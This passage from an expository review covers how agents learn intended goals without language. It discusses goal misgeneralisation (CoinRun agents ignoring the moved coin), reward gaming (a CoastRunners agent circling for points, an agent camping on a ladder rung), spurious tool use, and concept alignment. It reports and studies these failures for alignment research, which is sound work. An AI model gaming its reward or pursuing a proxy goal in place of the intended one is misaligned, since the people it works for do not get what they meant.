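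Without advice, the middle term drops out and the system no longer uses a language model. It learns from experience alone, and it solved all ten games within ten lives. An ordinary deep reinforcement learning network did not complete any level in that time. LLaMA-3.1-70B, a language model playing the games directly, never completed more than one level of any game, though it is much weaker than the models of 2026.

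This is the best evidence here that an agent can find an unstated goal quickly without using or learning from language. But the agent doesn't meet the condition on design, because the researchers supplied the vocabulary it builds its theories from. That vocabulary includes winning conditions such as "all the green objects are gone", and the model initially gives each kind of object a 10% chance of mattering to winning or losing. The model has to find out which winning condition applies, but it doesn't have to discover that games have winning conditions. Colas and colleagues suggest that future systems could learn a shared vocabulary of this kind through communication instead of starting with one.

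The deep reinforcement learning network had only ten lives to learn everything about objects, collisions and winning, so its failure doesn't show that words are necessary either. As with the Atari agents, a better test would use a network first trained on many other games, without any text.

### Using sentences to invent goals

An older line of research uses language differently, to let an agent think up goals it has never come across. In 2020, Cédric Colas, Tristan Karch and colleagues introduced an autotelic agent called IMAGINE in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. A simulated partner described in short sentences what the agent had just done. The agent used these sentences as goals and learned to judge from the scene whether each one had been achieved. Later, it made up new goals by swapping words that had appeared in similar sentences.

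In the agent's simulated world, animals grow when given food or water, but plants grow only when given water. The partner described animals growing but never plants growing. The agent could still set itself the goal of growing a plant by swapping words in these descriptions. At first it treated plants like animals and often brought them food. Because it had learned to recognise growth in general, it could tell that food did not work, and with practice it brought water more often.

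Colas and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what mattered. Agents that could not invent goals tried fewer kinds of interaction and did worse on sentences the researchers had held back. The agent also generalised much better when its network processed each object separately and then combined the results than when the network processed the whole scene at once.

These comparisons show that recombining the parts of familiar goals helps an agent, and the ability to do so is one of the four tests of a concept. They don't show that the parts have to be words. The researchers wrote a simple rule to swap the words, and a similar rule could in principle recombine DECSTR's lists of relations, for instance by taking "above" from a goal about two blocks and applying it to another pair. To test whether language itself adds anything, researchers would have to compare IMAGINE with an agent that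 recombines wordless goals. They would also have to explain where a wordless agent gets the parts, since IMAGINE got them from a partner that had already divided the world into animals, plants and growing.

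## Giving an agent an objective without words

A player who correctly guesses a game's goal finds out by winning, but an agent working for a person gets confirmation only if the person provides it. Without words, the person can give a reward, show an example of the desired result, demonstrate the task, choose between two attempts, or physically correct the agent while it works. Each gives the agent evidence about the intended goal, but that evidence nearly always fits other goals too.

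Suppose an agent can push a box around a room with a doorway and a window, and another agent outside tries to come in whenever it can. The person in charge might want the first agent to keep the doorway blocked, to keep the box by the doorway (perhaps because it belongs there), or to keep the other agent out. The table shows which scenes satisfy each goal.

| Scene | Door blocked | Box by the door | Other agent out |
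|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: the box fills the doorway and the other agent is outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barrel: a barrel fills the doorway, the box is across the room, and the other agent is outside | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gap: the box stands beside the open doorway and the other agent hasn't come in yet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Window: the box fills the doorway, but the other agent has climbed in through the window | Yes | Yes | No |

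The usual scene fits all three goals, but a person's responses to the barrel and window scenes distinguish them. Someone who accepts both wants the door blocked, someone who rejects only the barrel scene wants the box by the door, and someone who rejects only the window scene wants the other agent out.

### Rewards

A person or program can train the agent by reinforcement learning, giving it a reward after each step. The agent learns how good certain situations were, but not why, and learns nothing directly about situations it never encountered.

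Designers often reward something easy to measure instead of what they want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the in-game score as the reward because they assumed a high score meant finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the layout of the targets let the agent score highly by going in circles without finishing. A similar mistake with the door would be to reward every step on which the box is within one square of the doorway, because the agent could then earn full reward in the gap scene.

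Even a correct reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. Suppose the person rewards the agent only when the door is blocked, but trains it in rooms that have no window and nothing to push except the box. All three goals then lead to much the same behaviour. An agent that has learned a wrong one still earns nearly full reward, so training does little to correct it. The mistake appears only in a room with a window or a barrel. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an aim that coincided with the intended one only in training.

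### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

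When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could then find them anywhere. These agents could evidently learn to recognise the coin, but they did not need to during the original training. Agents needed more variety in a maze where they learned to find cheese in the top right corner. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, agents kept relying on its location until the area was quite large.

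Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun agent's behaviour with its value estimates. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, past the place its value network rated most highly. The policy had learned to move right, even though the value network had learned to assign high value to the wall. This complicates the idea that a value function could hold an agent's concept of success, because the agent may not act on those value estimates.

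An agent that blunders around has not misgeneralised its goal, so the definition has to separate purposeful behaviour from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, which gives the path a probability *p*ₐ(τ). The other is that the agent is following fixed reactions to what is in front of it, which gives a probability *p*_d(τ). Goal misgeneralisation requires that

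*p*ₐ(τ) > *p*_d(τ) on average, and that the agent earns little of the intended reward.

They tested this on artificial paths in a grid world. The estimated probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for paths that led reliably to the wrong square, compared with 7% for paths that imitated an agent that had only memorised a route. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

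### Why an agent learns one goal and not another

Agents sometimes learn to value a means to the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, before opening the last chest, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. An agent could likewise learn to value keeping a box by the door, and continue to do so after it has stopped being useful.

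The features an agent notices also matter. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more. The two results suggest that neither feature always matters more, and that a designer can't safely guess which one an agent will use.

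Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Twelve of the agents had a single goal, and the other 96 had one goal followed by another. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. To see whether its choices were consistent, they gave each object a score, *v*, and assumed that

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v*(A) − *v*(B))))

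Agents should choose an object over one that scores a point lower about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, so the agents had acquired fairly stable preferences about objects they had never had to choose between.

An agent's earlier goal still influenced it after the reward changed. If both goals were crosses, for example, the agent valued crosses more and learned less about the colour of the second cross. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history with a model that tracked only ten numbers. They tested one network design and one kind of maze, so the details may not hold elsewhere. If they do, an agent once rewarded for reaching boxes might learn to keep the box by the door, even from a perfect reward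 for blocking the door.

Agents that can use language can still make this kind of mistake. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned to search the web for factual questions and run Python code for mathematical ones. During training, a formatting cue accompanied the factual questions. When the researchers added that cue to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web.

### Training on the rooms that matter

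Adding rooms with windows would help the door agent, but the designer has to know that windows matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that looks for such cases automatically.

Ordinary training can fail to teach an agent the true goal when few training levels distinguish it from a false one. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of the training levels separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the false goal everywhere loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, training can settle on that agent. For instance, if 1% of rooms have windows and training gets within 2% of the best result, the agent may ignore the windows.

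Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earns there. For a policy π and a level *l*,

G(π, *l*) = max V(π′, *l*) − V(π, *l*)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Training then tries to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible. The rarity of a level no longer matters, because an agent that fails badly in even one level has a high worst regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best result on this measure is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the levels, when it can observe the whole level.

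In practice, a program keeps finding levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains it more on those. The researchers tested this in three small worlds, with these results:

| World | Standard training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Needed about 10% separating levels | All versions worked with 1% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Needed about 1% | Worked with fewer |
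| Keys and chests | Needed about 10% | Mixed: one version did worse than standard training |

The most advanced version worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. It could edit levels to make similar ones, and it calculated the best possible reward exactly. Other versions had to estimate the best possible reward from the rewards agents had achieved so far, which works badly when agents rarely do well. This explains the poor result with keys and chests.

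Regret-based training needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels as well as usual ones. If the reward is given only for blocking the door, an agent that blocks it has no regret even when someone climbs in through the window, so the program will not select that room. The method can therefore teach an agent what the reward formula means, but it can't detect that the person meant something else.

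In a 2023 paper, *CoinRun*, an agent called ACE kept learning on levels where the coin had moved, although it received no reward information there. The paper reports that ACE went for the coin. This approach is closer to what the door agent needs, because the door agent would use the new situation as a sign that two goals no longer lead to the same behavior.

### A picture of the result

A person can also show the agent what success looks like, for instance with a photograph of the box in the doorway. A goal-conditioned agent can use the photograph as its goal. But like the picture of stacked blocks, it doesn't show which details matter.

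Adding more pictures helps surprisingly little if the agent has no expectations about goals. Suppose the agent can encounter *N* different scenes, and a goal is any set of scenes that count as success. There are 2ᴺ such sets. If the person labels *k* of the scenes as successes or failures, the number of goals that fit all the labels is

2ᴺ⁻ᵏ

With 20 scenes, there are about a million possible goals, and five labels still leave 32,768. Any scene the person hasn't labelled is a success under exactly half of the remaining goals. The agent can therefore learn nothing about new scenes from the labels alone. It needs some reason to consider "door blocked" a more likely goal than an arbitrary collection of scenes.

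Pictures have two further problems in the door example. A picture shows one moment, but all three goals require keeping something true, so an agent might block the door with the box and then take the box away. It is also hard to show absence in a picture, because if the other agent isn't there, the learner can't tell whether its absence is the goal or a coincidence.

A photograph of the barrel scene would rule out the goal of keeping the box by the door. To distinguish between the other two goals, the person would also have to show the gap scene or the window scene and mark it as a success or a failure.

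### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows the result and what someone did to reach it, including which options they passed up. If a person carries a distant box to the door when a suitable barrel is already beside the door, the box itself probably matters. If the person blocks the door and then shuts the window, the goal is probably to keep someone out.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which is related to inverse planning, is a way to find a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that there are always many such functions, including one that gives zero reward for everything. Under that function all behaviour is equally good, so any demonstration is optimal.

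Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Langosco and colleagues cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who distinguish this kind of ambiguity from a second kind, where two rewards agree on the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The three door goals are an example of the second kind. Repeating the demonstration in the same room can't separate them, but a demonstration in a room with a window or a barrel can.

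A common way to deal with the zero reward is to assume, as inverse planning does, that people choose better paths more often, but not always. If every path earned zero, all paths would be equally likely, and someone would be unlikely to push a box straight into a doorway. A purposeful demonstration is therefore evidence for a reward that favors it.

### Inferring a goal after practising alone

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, built an agent that uses this idea after practising without rewards or demonstrations. Its practice has three parts:

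1. The agent looks through the states it has visited and chooses an unusual one as its goal.
2. It tries to reach that state, using a version of the contrastive method that learns which futures follow from which actions.
3. A separate network looks at the agent's path and learns to guess the goal. The agent chose the goal itself, so it can supply the correct answer.

After training, the agent sees one demonstration, infers the goal and pursues it without further learning. If the demonstration is a path τ, the probability of a goal *g* is

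P(*g* | τ) ∝ P(*g*) × exp(*R*(τ, *g*)) / *Z*(*g*)

where *R*(τ, *g*) is the total reward that the path would earn if *g* were the goal. *Z*(*g*) adds up exp(*R*) over all possible paths, weighted by how likely the world makes them, and it is larger for goals that are easy to reach. Dividing by it means that a demonstration counts for more when it reaches a difficult goal.

Wantlin and colleagues use a world with two states to show why this matters. A demonstrator starts in state 1 and keeps trying to reach state 2, where it can stay for good. Each attempt succeeds half the time. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the demonstrator spends two thirds of its weighted time in state 1. A method that infers the goal from this weighted time would wrongly identify state 1 as the goal. The same mistake could arise when a person spends several minutes pushing a heavy box across a room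 and only a moment putting it in the doorway. In the two-state world, the mistake occurs only if each step counts less than two thirds as much as the one before, so it is a weaker objection to systems that give later steps nearly full weight.

In tests with simulated robots that walked, reached and pushed objects, the agent recovered more of the demonstrator's reward than earlier methods did. It could also imitate running forward, jumping and flipping, as long as its goals could include the speed and position of the robot's body.

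The agent acts first and interprets others' behavior afterwards, as the action account proposes for infants. However, each demonstration came as a list of states and actions in the agent's own format, so the agent never had to match another body to its own. The demonstrators were trained policies rather than people, and Wantlin and colleagues say that applying the method to people would need more research.

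The inferred goal is also a single state, which can include details such as speed if the designers add them. If a person demonstrates blocking the door with a box, the agent could infer that the box should be at a certain spot. This goal is closest to keeping the box by the door, whatever the person intended.

### Choosing between two attempts

Some goals are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. A person can watch two recordings of an agent and pick the better one, and a network can learn a reward function from many such choices. The usual formula is the one Brown and Young used for their agents' choices, now applied to the person:

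P(prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

The choice between two attempts depends only on the difference in their rewards. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the choice, so comparisons can't show whether either attempt was good enough. Each choice also gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely goals.

Well-chosen comparisons can distinguish the door goals. A person who prefers the barrel scene to the gap scene doesn't mainly want the box by the door. If that person also prefers the window scene to the gap scene, the goal is to keep the door blocked; otherwise, it is to keep the other agent out. But someone who cares only about keeping the other agent out has no reason to prefer either scene in the first comparison. If the learning agent treats an arbitrary answer as a real preference, it will learn something false.

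Another problem is that people may favour an attempt because it looks promising. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses Atari agents trained with learned reward functions that gave reward when success was still approaching. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned function rewarded it for being close to success. In reinforcement learning terms, the function represented value (expected future reward) instead of reward.

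The same confusion can arise in the door example. A person who watches two unfinished attempts will prefer the one where the box is nearer the door. An agent that treats this preference as a reward for nearness could leave the box beside the doorway indefinitely.

### Pushing the robot's arm

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned movement once the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the push as evidence about what the person wants. If someone pushes down the arm of a robot carrying a cup of coffee, the robot should infer that it ought to carry the cup lower, and continue to do so after the person lets go.

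An extended version of this work, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), assumes that the person has a reward function of the form

*r* = *w*·φ − λ‖*u*‖²

Here φ is a list of features, such as how upright the cup is and how close it is to the table. The robot doesn't know the weights *w*, which measure how much the person cares about each feature. The last term penalizes the person's effort, where *u* is the force applied and λ is a positive constant. Pushing takes effort, so a person should push only when the robot is doing something that seems wrong.

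In simplified form, the robot compares its planned path with the path the push suggests, and changes its estimate of the weights:

*w*′ = *w* + α(φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path))

where α sets how quickly it learns. Suppose the robot's weights are 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.8 for keeping the cup upright, and α is 1. A person pushes the arm down, which raises the closeness feature by 0.3, but accidentally tilts the cup and lowers the upright feature by 0.1. The new weights are 0.5 and 0.7. The robot has correctly learned to stay closer to the table, but has also learned to care less about spilling coffee.

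Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning by changing only the weight of the feature that best matches the push. In this example, the robot would keep its weight of 0.8 for an upright cup. In a study with a seven-joint robot arm, participants corrected a robot that had started with the wrong objective, and they preferred robots that learned from their pushes. Learning weights also lets the robot generalise, so after a correction near one table, it will move closer to the next table too.

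A person may correct a robot arm with several related pushes, for example by first moving it away from an obstacle and then turning it upright. Earlier methods did not account for how one push relates to the next, so *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a way for the robot to learn from such sequences.

Suppose the robot leaves the box slightly to one side of the door, and the person pushes the robot's arm until the box fills the doorway. This rules out the goal of having the box anywhere near the door, but fits the other two goals equally well. To distinguish those two, the person could wait until the other agent heads for the window and then push the arm toward the window.

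What the robot learns from any of these pushes depends on its list of features. If the list includes the size of the gap in the doorway, the robot can learn to close gaps. If it includes only the position of the box, the robot will learn that the box belongs 20 centimetres further left.

### What having the concept already would change

Evidence from any channel can only select among goals that the agent can already represent or can learn to represent during training. Combining channels doesn't remove this limit. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that a robot that learns from several kinds of feedback needs either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to search for the best behaviour.

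An agent that already had a concept of blocking could need far fewer examples. With only three candidate goals, two well-chosen scenes are enough to tell them apart, however many scenes the world contains. Sigaud and colleagues see a similar pattern in children, who need some free play with unfamiliar objects before an adult can usefully guide them. The contrastive agent offers some experimental support, since practice alone prepared it to learn from one demonstration. However, its candidate goals were states rather than concepts.

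Concepts help an agent only if they include the right one. Suppose the person wants the door blocked and judges the four scenes accordingly, and the agent assumes each judgement has a 90% chance of being correct. The table compares an agent that considers all three goals with one that lacks the concept of blocking. Both start by treating their candidate goals as equally likely.

| Judgements so far | Three candidates: blocked / box / out | Two candidates: box / out |
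|---|---|---|
| Usual scene accepted | 33% / 33% / 33% | 50% / 50% |
| Barrel scene also accepted | 47% / 5% / 47% | 10% / 90% |
| Window scene also accepted | 82% / 9% / 9% | 50% / 50% |
| Gap scene rejected | 98% / 1% / 1% | 50% / 50% |

After two judgements, the agent without the concept is 90% sure that the person wants the other agent kept out. It is wrong, and would shut the window needlessly. More evidence removes its confidence but can't lead it to the right goal, because a goal it never considers has zero probability whatever the evidence.

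The agent could still notice that something is missing, because each of its candidates fits only two of the four judgements and it expects nine out of ten judgements to be correct. It could then try to form a new concept or ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, where asking carries a penalty. A person could answer the door agent without words by showing it which action to take. The agent would then know what to do in that room, but it would still need the concept of blocking to apply the answer in the next one.

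## Whether the agent's concept is the one we meant, and whether language is needed

The door agent that had no concept of blocking could only choose between wrong goals, however many scenes the person judged. An agent may also have a concept that differs from the intended one only in some cases. For example, it might treat any doorway it can't see through as blocked. Researchers use the term concept alignment for agreement between the concepts a person and an agent use to describe the same situation.

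Language could be necessary in two senses. An agent might need it to have goal concepts at all, or a person and an agent might need it to agree on a complicated objective. The second can be true without the first. For example, an agent could learn the concept of blocking without words, but its owner might still have no practical way, without language, to ask it to keep the door blocked except during a fire.

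### When the person has the simpler picture

Inverse planning normally assumes that the person sees the same options as the observer. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) study what happens when this assumption is false. People often plan with a simplified picture of a situation, which they call a construal. For example, someone who doesn't want to be hit by a bicycle may still stand in a bike lane because they haven't noticed it.

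In their main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The researchers turned this into mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The obstacles are dark blue blocks, some of which contain lighter squares, called notches, that a person can walk through. One simulated person prefers pink but ignores the notches. This person reaches pink in the one maze with a way round the blocks and settles for yellow in the other two.

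A numerical example shows how an observer could go wrong. Suppose that people who think both goals are reachable choose their favourite 90% of the time, and that people who think only one is reachable always go to that one. Before watching, the observer thinks pink and yellow are equally likely to be the person's favourite, and that the person is equally likely to notice or miss the notches.

| Explanation | Probability of pink, then yellow, then yellow |
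|---|---|
| Prefers pink and notices notches | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow and notices notches | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers pink and misses notches | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow and misses notches | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes everyone notices the notches compares only the top two rows and gives pink a 10% chance of being the favourite. An observer who considers all four rows gives pink an 83% chance and is 92% sure the person missed the notches.

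Much of this depends on the maze where both goals look reachable. If the observer had seen only the other two mazes and considered all four explanations, it would give pink a 36% probability, compared with about 1% for the observer who assumes that everyone notices. Allowing for a simpler picture removes the false certainty, but the observer still needs a scene that reveals the true preference.

Rane and colleagues' own model compares every step of the path, not just the goal the person reaches. It estimates

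P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*)

where ζ is the path, *R* is what the person finds rewarding and *T̃* is the person's picture of what each action does. In the difficult case, this model correctly inferred a preference for pink, while a model that estimated only *R* was confident that the person preferred yellow.

They also give an upper limit on the reward an observer could lose by ignoring *T̃*:

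loss ≤ γ × *R*max × *D* / (1 − γ)²

*R*max is the largest reward for one step, and *D* measures the largest gap between what an action does and what the person thinks it does, on a scale from 0 to 2. If γ is 0.9 and *R*max is 1, the limit is 90*D*. A person who expects a notch to stop them is completely wrong about that step, so *D* is 2 and the limit is 180. But total reward in such a world must be between −10 and 10, so no loss could exceed 20. The formula is informative when the person's beliefs are slightly wrong, but the simulations are better evidence for cases like the notches.

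One hundred people watched the same paths and judged which goal each person preferred. They were right 98% or 99% of the time in three scenarios and 70% of the time in the difficult one. Their answers correlated more closely with the joint model (0.97) than with the model that ignored construals (0.76), though these figures are rough because there were only four scenarios. Participants had read in the instructions that some people overlook notches and that everyone goes to their favourite goal if it seems accessible. The study therefore shows that people can allow for a difference in concepts once someone has pointed it out in words, but not that they would have suspected the difference themselves.

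The researchers also helped the model by supplying both pictures of the maze. The model had the concept of a notch and had to allow for a person who lacked it. The door agent has the opposite problem, since the person's concept is missing from its list. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list like theirs would not be enough in real settings, which have countless more features.

### Whether similar learning produces similar concepts

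Mismatches would be less common if agents and people tended to form the same concepts. In *Concept Safety*, Kaj Sotala (2015) discusses the hypothesis that for a given task and kind of data there is one best way to organise the data, which different learners will naturally find. In the abstract of another paper from that year, published by the AI safety institute MIRI, he argues that people's brains seem to generate concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. An AI that used similar ones might learn similar concepts, including those that nobody can define exactly, such as well-being and rights.

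Vision provides some support for the idea that different learners arrive at similar concepts. In a reply to Sotala's post, Jacob Cannell points out that an early visual area of the brain breaks images down into small striped patterns, and that most networks trained on natural images learn similar patterns in their first layer. This would be an impressive coincidence if there were no best way to break images down. But these patterns are very different from a concept such as blocking, which depends on what would have happened without the obstacle.

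Sotala replied that AI and human concepts will match only if two more assumptions hold. The same organisation must be best for both brain cells and digital computers, and evolution must have brought the brain close to it. He thinks whether the second assumption holds depends on the subject. People combine sight and touch almost as well as they theoretically could, but he expects the brain to be much less efficient at evolutionarily recent tasks such as abstract mathematics.

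The hypothesis also concerns learners with the same task, and an agent's task may differ from ours. A narrow doorway is effectively blocked for someone moving a piano but open for someone carrying a letter. Two people in the same house can form different categories because they have different jobs, and an agent that needs only to earn its reward may have no use for our categories.

In *My new paper*, his announcement of the 2015 paper, Sotala names several complications, and each of them affects the concept of blocking:

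- Human thought is embodied. A fallen tree blocks a walker but not a drone, so the two could share the general idea and still disagree about most actual obstacles. If Mandler is right that the idea of trying draws on a feeling of effort, an agent without that feeling may form a thinner concept.
- Human thinking may contain leftovers of evolution. If infants start with mechanisms that pick out agents and objects, as Carey believes, then giving an agent similar experiences won't be enough.
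- Concepts are social. A strip of police tape across a doorway keeps people out although anyone could walk through it. An agent that learned about obstacles by pushing them would class the doorway as open.

More worryingly, an agent's concepts might cut across ours instead of being finer or coarser versions of them. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the history of science. Followers of Aristotle and of Newton both spoke of "motion", but the Aristotelians wanted to explain changes of quality and the Newtonians the movement of projectiles. Neither group could assess the other's claims in its own terms. An agent might similarly form one concept for anything whose removal would raise its expected reward, including a box in a corridor, a flat battery and a broken motor. This concept could be very useful to the agent, but it isn't what we mean by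 "blocking".

### Comparing the two

Even if a person and an agent have formed similar concepts, researchers still have to verify it. Rane and colleagues describe methods that compare the pattern of similarities inside one system with the pattern inside another. For the door scenes, a researcher could check whether the person and the agent treat the same pairs of scenes as alike.

The result depends heavily on the scenes. Suppose the person wants the door blocked and the agent's concept is "box by the door". The person and the agent agree about all three pairs drawn from the usual scene, the window scene, and an open doorway with the box far away. They agree about only two of the six pairs drawn from the usual, barrel, gap and window scenes. Rane and colleagues add that a matching pattern doesn't guarantee that the model uses a concept the way people do, so researchers also need to intervene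 on the representation.

The limited direct evidence about goal concepts doesn't suggest that agents easily arrive at the same ones. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes relied more on colour than shape, while Brown and Young's 2026 agents usually relied more on shape. If agents in fairly similar worlds can differ on something this basic, there is little reason to expect their concepts to match people's without further help. Neural networks trained on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark also failed to form expectations that 11-month-olds already have about agents. These networks all had narrow training, however, and the CoinRun agents learned about the coin once its position varied.

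Sotala suggests directly training an AI's concepts to resemble human ones. Researchers would train a classifier to recognise concepts from recordings of human brain activity, then train the AI so that the same classifier also works on its internal activity. The method would still need recordings from cases where human and AI concepts might differ, because an AI that matched people perfectly on ordinary doorways could still be wrong about police tape.

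### Choosing a goal from what the agent already knows

A different proposal from AI alignment researchers accepts that an agent will form its own concepts and tries to make use of them. Instead of building up a goal through rewards, a person would look for a suitable representation that the agent already has and make that its goal. This involves four steps:

1. Train the agent by any method that teaches it a lot about the world, such as predicting what happens next.
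2. Record its internal activity in situations that involve the intended concept, and find what they have in common.
3. Check the candidate by seeing when else it becomes active and what it is connected to.
4. Change the part of the agent that evaluates plans, so that plans involving this representation score highly.

In a simple version, the value of a plan is a weighted sum of the representations it activates:

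V(plan) = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *c*₁ is how strongly the plan activates the first representation, and *w*₁ is how much the agent values it. The last step gives the chosen representation a high weight and most others low weights.

Selecting a goal could take much less evidence than teaching one. If the agent has 1,000 representations and one of them is right, ten scenes could identify it, provided each scene ruled out half of those remaining.

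Most versions of the proposal rely on language somewhere. One suggestion is to record what is active in the agent when a person in a video says the name of the concept. This wouldn't work for an agent that has never encountered speech or text, but a researcher could instead record its activity while it blocks a doorway or watches another agent do so. Selecting a goal this way requires the agent to have the concept, but not a word for it.

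### Selecting a stand-in by mistake

The researcher may mistake a representation of something that merely accompanies the concept for a representation of the concept itself. Activity that occurs when someone says "blocked" might represent the spoken word. In an agent without language, activity that occurs when a box fills the doorway might represent the doorway looking dark.

Suppose the agent represents both whether the way is blocked, *B*, and whether the doorway looks dark, *D*:

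| Scene | *B* | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the doorway | 1 | 1 |
| Open doorway | 0 | 0 |
| Glass panel in the doorway | 1 | 0 |
| Dark curtain in the doorway | 0 | 1 |

If the researcher subtracts the agent's activity in the second scene from its activity in the first, the difference is (1, 1). If that difference becomes the goal, then V = *B* + *D*, and a curtain is worth as much as a glass panel. An agent that finds curtains easier to carry will hang a curtain, which doesn't keep anyone out.

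With all four scenes, the average activity is (1, 0.5) when the way is blocked and (0, 0.5) when it is open. The difference is (1, 0), so V = *B*, as intended. The researcher therefore needs the same kind of revealing scenes as someone who trains the agent with rewards, and has to think to include glass and curtains. But with this method, the researcher can examine the candidate before the agent acts on it.

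A related worry is that an agent might make itself believe that the door is blocked, since that would seem to satisfy its goal. Defenders of the proposal answer that the agent judges every plan by its current values, so a plan that leaves the door open and changes only the agent's beliefs scores badly. This is a good answer if the agent values blocked doors, but if it values dark doorways, a curtain would satisfy that value without any self-deception.

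Critics also argue that an agent can't care about a difference it can't perceive, while defenders reply that people care about things they will never see. The limit seems to be what the agent can represent. It can value a blocked door that it isn't looking at. But if nothing inside it distinguishes a bolted door from one that is merely shut, no change to its weights will make it prefer the bolted one.

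Two results from earlier experiments suggest practical difficulties. An agent that valued only a blocked door might neglect to charge its battery, so advocates propose letting useful steps acquire some value of their own. But an agent could come to value keys it has no use for in the same way, as in the mazes with keys and chests. The CoinRun agent ran past the place that its value network rated highest, so changing that network after training would not have changed where the agent went. The proposal requires an agent that chooses by evaluating plans. Bush and colleagues redirected their Sokoban agent by changing its internal activity, but they changed only its planned route, not its objective.

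### When the chosen concept comes apart

A representation that is right today can become ambiguous later. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses this problem as concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to different situations. For instance, a classifier that recognises hot dogs might have to label a combination of sausage and bread that it has never seen.

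The concept of blocking would quickly raise such questions. A turnstile lets people out but not in, and a net stops people but not cats. In training, "nothing gets through" and "no person gets in" may always have been true together, so the agent could have used one representation for both. When only one of them is true, the agent has to choose between them, and the selection procedure doesn't determine which it chooses. Advocates of selecting goals admit that they have no control over this step. A person who could talk to the agent might tell it that cats are allowed through.

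### LaCroix's argument that alignment needs language

The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is more than a convenience here. He claims that robust value alignment is impossible without it, as he had in a 2022 draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*. By an AI system's values he means its objective functions, the formulas that it optimises, and by linguistic communication he means more or less natural language. His main argument has three premises:

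1. The alignment problem is a type of principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).
2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about unequal information, and not about conflicting aims as such.
3. Language is a uniquely powerful and flexible way to transfer information, to any degree of detail.

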